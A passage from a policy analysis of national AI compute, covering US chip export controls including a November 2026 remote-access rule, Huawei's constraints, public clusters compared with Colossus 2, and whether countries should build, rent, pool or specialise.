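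In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework, whose main requirements had not yet taken effect. It negotiated with individual governments instead. McGuire mentions a planned sale of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates, and the administration approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each batch would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the capacity Epoch AI projected for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The Emirates would therefore need more approvals, or a tenant with its own licence, to reach the capacity projected for that phase.

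### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally use advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. BIS (2026) says its new rule should stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical exports.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

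12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

This is about 0.05% of Colossus 2. A company renting 760 H100s could repeat the final training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but it couldn't come close to matching a current frontier run. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster. It also covers chips that a data centre starts using for Chinese customers after the original export. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

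The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the country tiers.

This would not change China's frontier by location, since the rented chips were never in China, but it could greatly reduce the size of the largest cluster that Chinese developers can use. It may also slow growth in Malaysia, where The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes a risk to projects that depend on Chinese demand. American companies could take over some of that capacity, which would change Malaysia's customers but not its frontier.

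### Public investment

Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending across the 185 projects in the CNAS index. The table compares some public or government-backed clusters with Colossus 2.

| Cluster | Status | Chips | H100-equivalents | Disclosed cost | Share of Colossus 2 |
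|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactory | Planned | About 100,000 | 228,000 if B300s | €20 billion for up to five | 15% |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Operating | Over 4,000 Blackwell | About 9,000 | $3.54 billion | 0.6% |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Operating | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 | – | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | Operating | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | £225 million | 0.4% |
| Adastra2, France | Operating | 112 MI300A | About 110 | €25 million | 0.01% |

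Prabhakar and colleagues report an official 16-bit peak of 6.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s for Japan's ABCI 3.0. Multiplying the number of H200 chips in the cluster by the H200's dense rate gives 6.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the official figure isn't inflated by assuming sparsity.

A cluster's budget is a poor guide to its size. The Abu Dhabi budget works out to almost $900,000 per chip and the French one to over €220,000, so both must cover much more than the listed chips. The Abu Dhabi cluster gives the Emirates' frontier a provisional minimum of about 9,000 H100-equivalents until Stargate UAE is confirmed to be running.

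The gigafactories are the only projects in the table meant for frontier training, but none is operating yet. A gigafactory with 100,000 B300s would be only half the size that the private site at Sines in Portugal is due to reach in September 2027.

Isambard-AI is the main part of Britain's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to public machines. The government wants to expand the resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. The world's largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so Britain's public machines would fall further behind even if the government met its target. The gap matters less for the researchers the machines serve, because most academic projects don't need a frontier cluster.

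### Do controls slow a rival or speed up its industry?

The production figures are the best evidence that export controls slow China down. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and it can't compensate by making more of them because it doesn't have enough memory. Huawei has also relied on foreign parts whenever it could get them. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

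Controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the restrictions, and by May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50%. Huang wanted permission to sell more, so he had a reason to stress the loss. According to Epoch AI, developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults that the company can fix, which makes the next developer's work easier. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where American control of GPS led Europe and China to build their own systems and Russia to revive its own.

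Supporters of H200 sales hoped that Nvidia's chips would keep Chinese companies from switching to Huawei's. McGuire argues that China needs imported chips so badly that its earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Both views are harder to hold now that Washington has approved the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and Beijing has still held most of them back to reduce its dependence on American technology. China seems willing to accept a lower compute frontier for now to build a stronger chip industry.

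Export controls can slow China's clusters and strengthen Huawei's position at the same time. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while controls on memory and lithography stop Huawei from meeting that demand. Until about 2028, the shortage clearly matters more, and a big delivery of H200s would raise China's frontier much faster than Huawei could. This is less clear for the 2030s, when Chinese memory production may be large enough for several huge clusters a year. By then, the customers and software Huawei gained under the controls could benefit China more than the missed chips would have.

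### Build, rent, pool or specialise

Building a frontier cluster at home gives a government legal control over the site and gives local engineers experience with large training runs. But the country still depends on the United States for replacement chips and upgrades. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. The cluster also falls behind the leader quickly. At the present rate of growth, one with 12% of the leader's capacity would have about 1% two years later. A government can avoid most of the cost by attracting foreign companies, as Malaysia, Norway and Portugal have done, but then it doesn't own the chips.

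Renting chips is quicker and lets a country use new ones without buying them, but another government can cut off access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required licences for any foreign person to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored foreign access to the more widely used model on 1 July. That order covered models, but the November rule shows that the US government is also willing to restrict rented chips.

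Countries can pool their spending to build a larger cluster at a shared site without spending more in total. If ten governments each spent $300 million on B300s, they could have ten clusters of 17,000 H100-equivalents each or one of 170,000, which would be larger than any known site in China. Only the host's national compute frontier would rise, so the others would need a treaty or contract that guaranteed their share of the cluster's time.

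Belfield proposes a much larger version, in which the United States and its allies would run frontier training together with private companies. He estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of H100s, 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies or states could afford alone. He would start with a pilot project and invest more if it worked. He thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. But he wrote in 2024, and allies that lost access to American models without warning in 2026 may now prefer a regional project that the United States doesn't lead.

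**Specialise.** A country can leave frontier training to others and concentrate on running models, adapting open ones and training smaller ones for its own needs. South Korea's A.X K1 shows what this takes. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the model on up to 1,536 H200s in about 73 days. It has 33 billion active parameters and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

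At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could train South Korea's model in about an hour. The model still gives South Korea a system it can inspect, change and run at home. Countries that adapt foreign open models avoid even this training run, but they depend on American and Chinese developers continuing to release them.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining guaranteed access to foreign models, domestic control over running models, open models as a backup, and shared regional capacity. For most middle powers, this is a better plan than building a national frontier cluster. A few thousand modern chips would let a government keep important services running if it lost foreign access, and a share in a regional site would be a more realistic way to do large training runs. Building alone makes sense mainly for a country with cheap power, tens of billions of dollars to spend repeatedly, and a firm agreement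 on chip supplies. The United Arab Emirates comes closest to meeting these conditions, though it still depends on American licences.
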